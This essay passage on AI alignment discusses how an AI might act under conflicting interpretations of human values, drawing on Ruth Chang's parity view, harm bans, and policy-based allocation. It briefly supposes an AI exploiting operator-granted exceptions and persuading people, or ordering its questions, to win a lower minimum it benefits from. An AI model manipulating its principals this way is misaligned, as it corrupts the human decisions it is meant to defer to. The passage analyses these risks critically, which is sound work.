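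Doing nothing isn't always safe. In the reading group, one participant proposed that an AI should do no harm. Another replied that an AI able to foresee all the consequences of its choices would find that every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody, so a complete ban on harm would forbid everything. The AI would have to weigh smaller harms against larger ones, which the ban was meant to avoid. The first participant answered that someone who does nothing doesn't cause what follows. That distinction works fairly well for a bystander but is much less clear for a system that runs a hospital or a power grid, where doing nothing could be disastrous.

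People who operate a system that blocks most plans will want to make exceptions, and an AI that maximizes could exploit them. For example, if three readings each require 40 units for a different good and the budget is 100, no plan can satisfy all three. The operators might then decide to ignore the reading that protects good 3. An AI that maximizes good 1 would choose 60, 40 and 0, although 40, 40 and 20 would also meet the remaining requirements. Lowering every requirement to a third of the budget would force an even split. Duffey acknowledges that small changes in an institution's limits can greatly change which policies pass, so an exception that seemed minor could do a lot of damage.

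Designers could ensure that an AI always has a permitted option by allowing any plan that is at least as good as doing nothing on every reading of human values, since doing nothing would always qualify. But this rule would block any change that is worse on even one reading, however bad the present situation is. An AI that had to redistribute a fixed budget could rarely act, because spending more on one good would mean spending less on another.

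### Asking people

Ruth Chang, who holds that two careers can be on a par, wants machines to leave choices between such options to people. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that AI must learn to recognize hard choices and present them to us, and that this will be expensive but is necessary for alignment. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang traced misalignment to two basic mistakes about human values in AI design. She now leads a project to develop an alternative. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, mentions recruitment and criminal justice among the areas where AI systems increasingly face hard choices.

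Chang thinks people can resolve a hard choice by committing to one of the options. If someone is torn between philosophy and law, committing to philosophy gives her a new reason to be a philosopher. If this is right, an AI can't replace the person by predicting what she would commit to, because the reason doesn't exist until she commits. A system for allocating resources could wait for people to commit to a minimum and then drop the readings that conflict with it.

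This gives an AI a different reason to ask than Russell's uncertain machines have. Suppose an AI must choose between the two extremes in the earlier two-good example, and thinks that one of the two readings at the ends of the range is correct, with equal probability. Either extreme is worth 50 on average, but the AI could get 75 if it learned which reading was correct, so it would give up as much as 25 units of value to find out. If neither reading is correct, people's answer can't reveal a hidden fact, and an AI that seeks only information has no reason to ask. Designers would have to make it treat people's decisions as settling an open question.

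An AI that cares about the answer may also try to influence it. If it maximizes good 1 subject to whatever minimum people choose, it can have 90 units when they choose 5 but only 70 when they choose 15, so it gains by persuading them to choose the lower minimum. The order of its questions could also influence the answer. In Arrhenius's example, people might approve each step from a small, happy population to a huge one with very low welfare, although they would have refused the direct change. An AI that wants to ask people must therefore also want an answer it hasn't influenced.

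Asking is also slow. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices and can't hand each one to the driver. An AI could instead pick at random, which is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. But it seems wrong for a choice like that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French or care for his mother. The AI could also resolve hard choices by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build such an AI, because its objectives could drift away from human ones and become harder to track.

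People can sometimes save time by choosing a policy instead of deciding each case. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They discarded any policy that was worse than another in every respect, showed how the rest traded off deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, and left the choice among those to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, a computer can rank the patients for each new liver without further input from them. This works because the decisions are alike and people understand what is at stake in them. A more general AI would keep facing decisions that no existing policy covers, and would have to recognize them.
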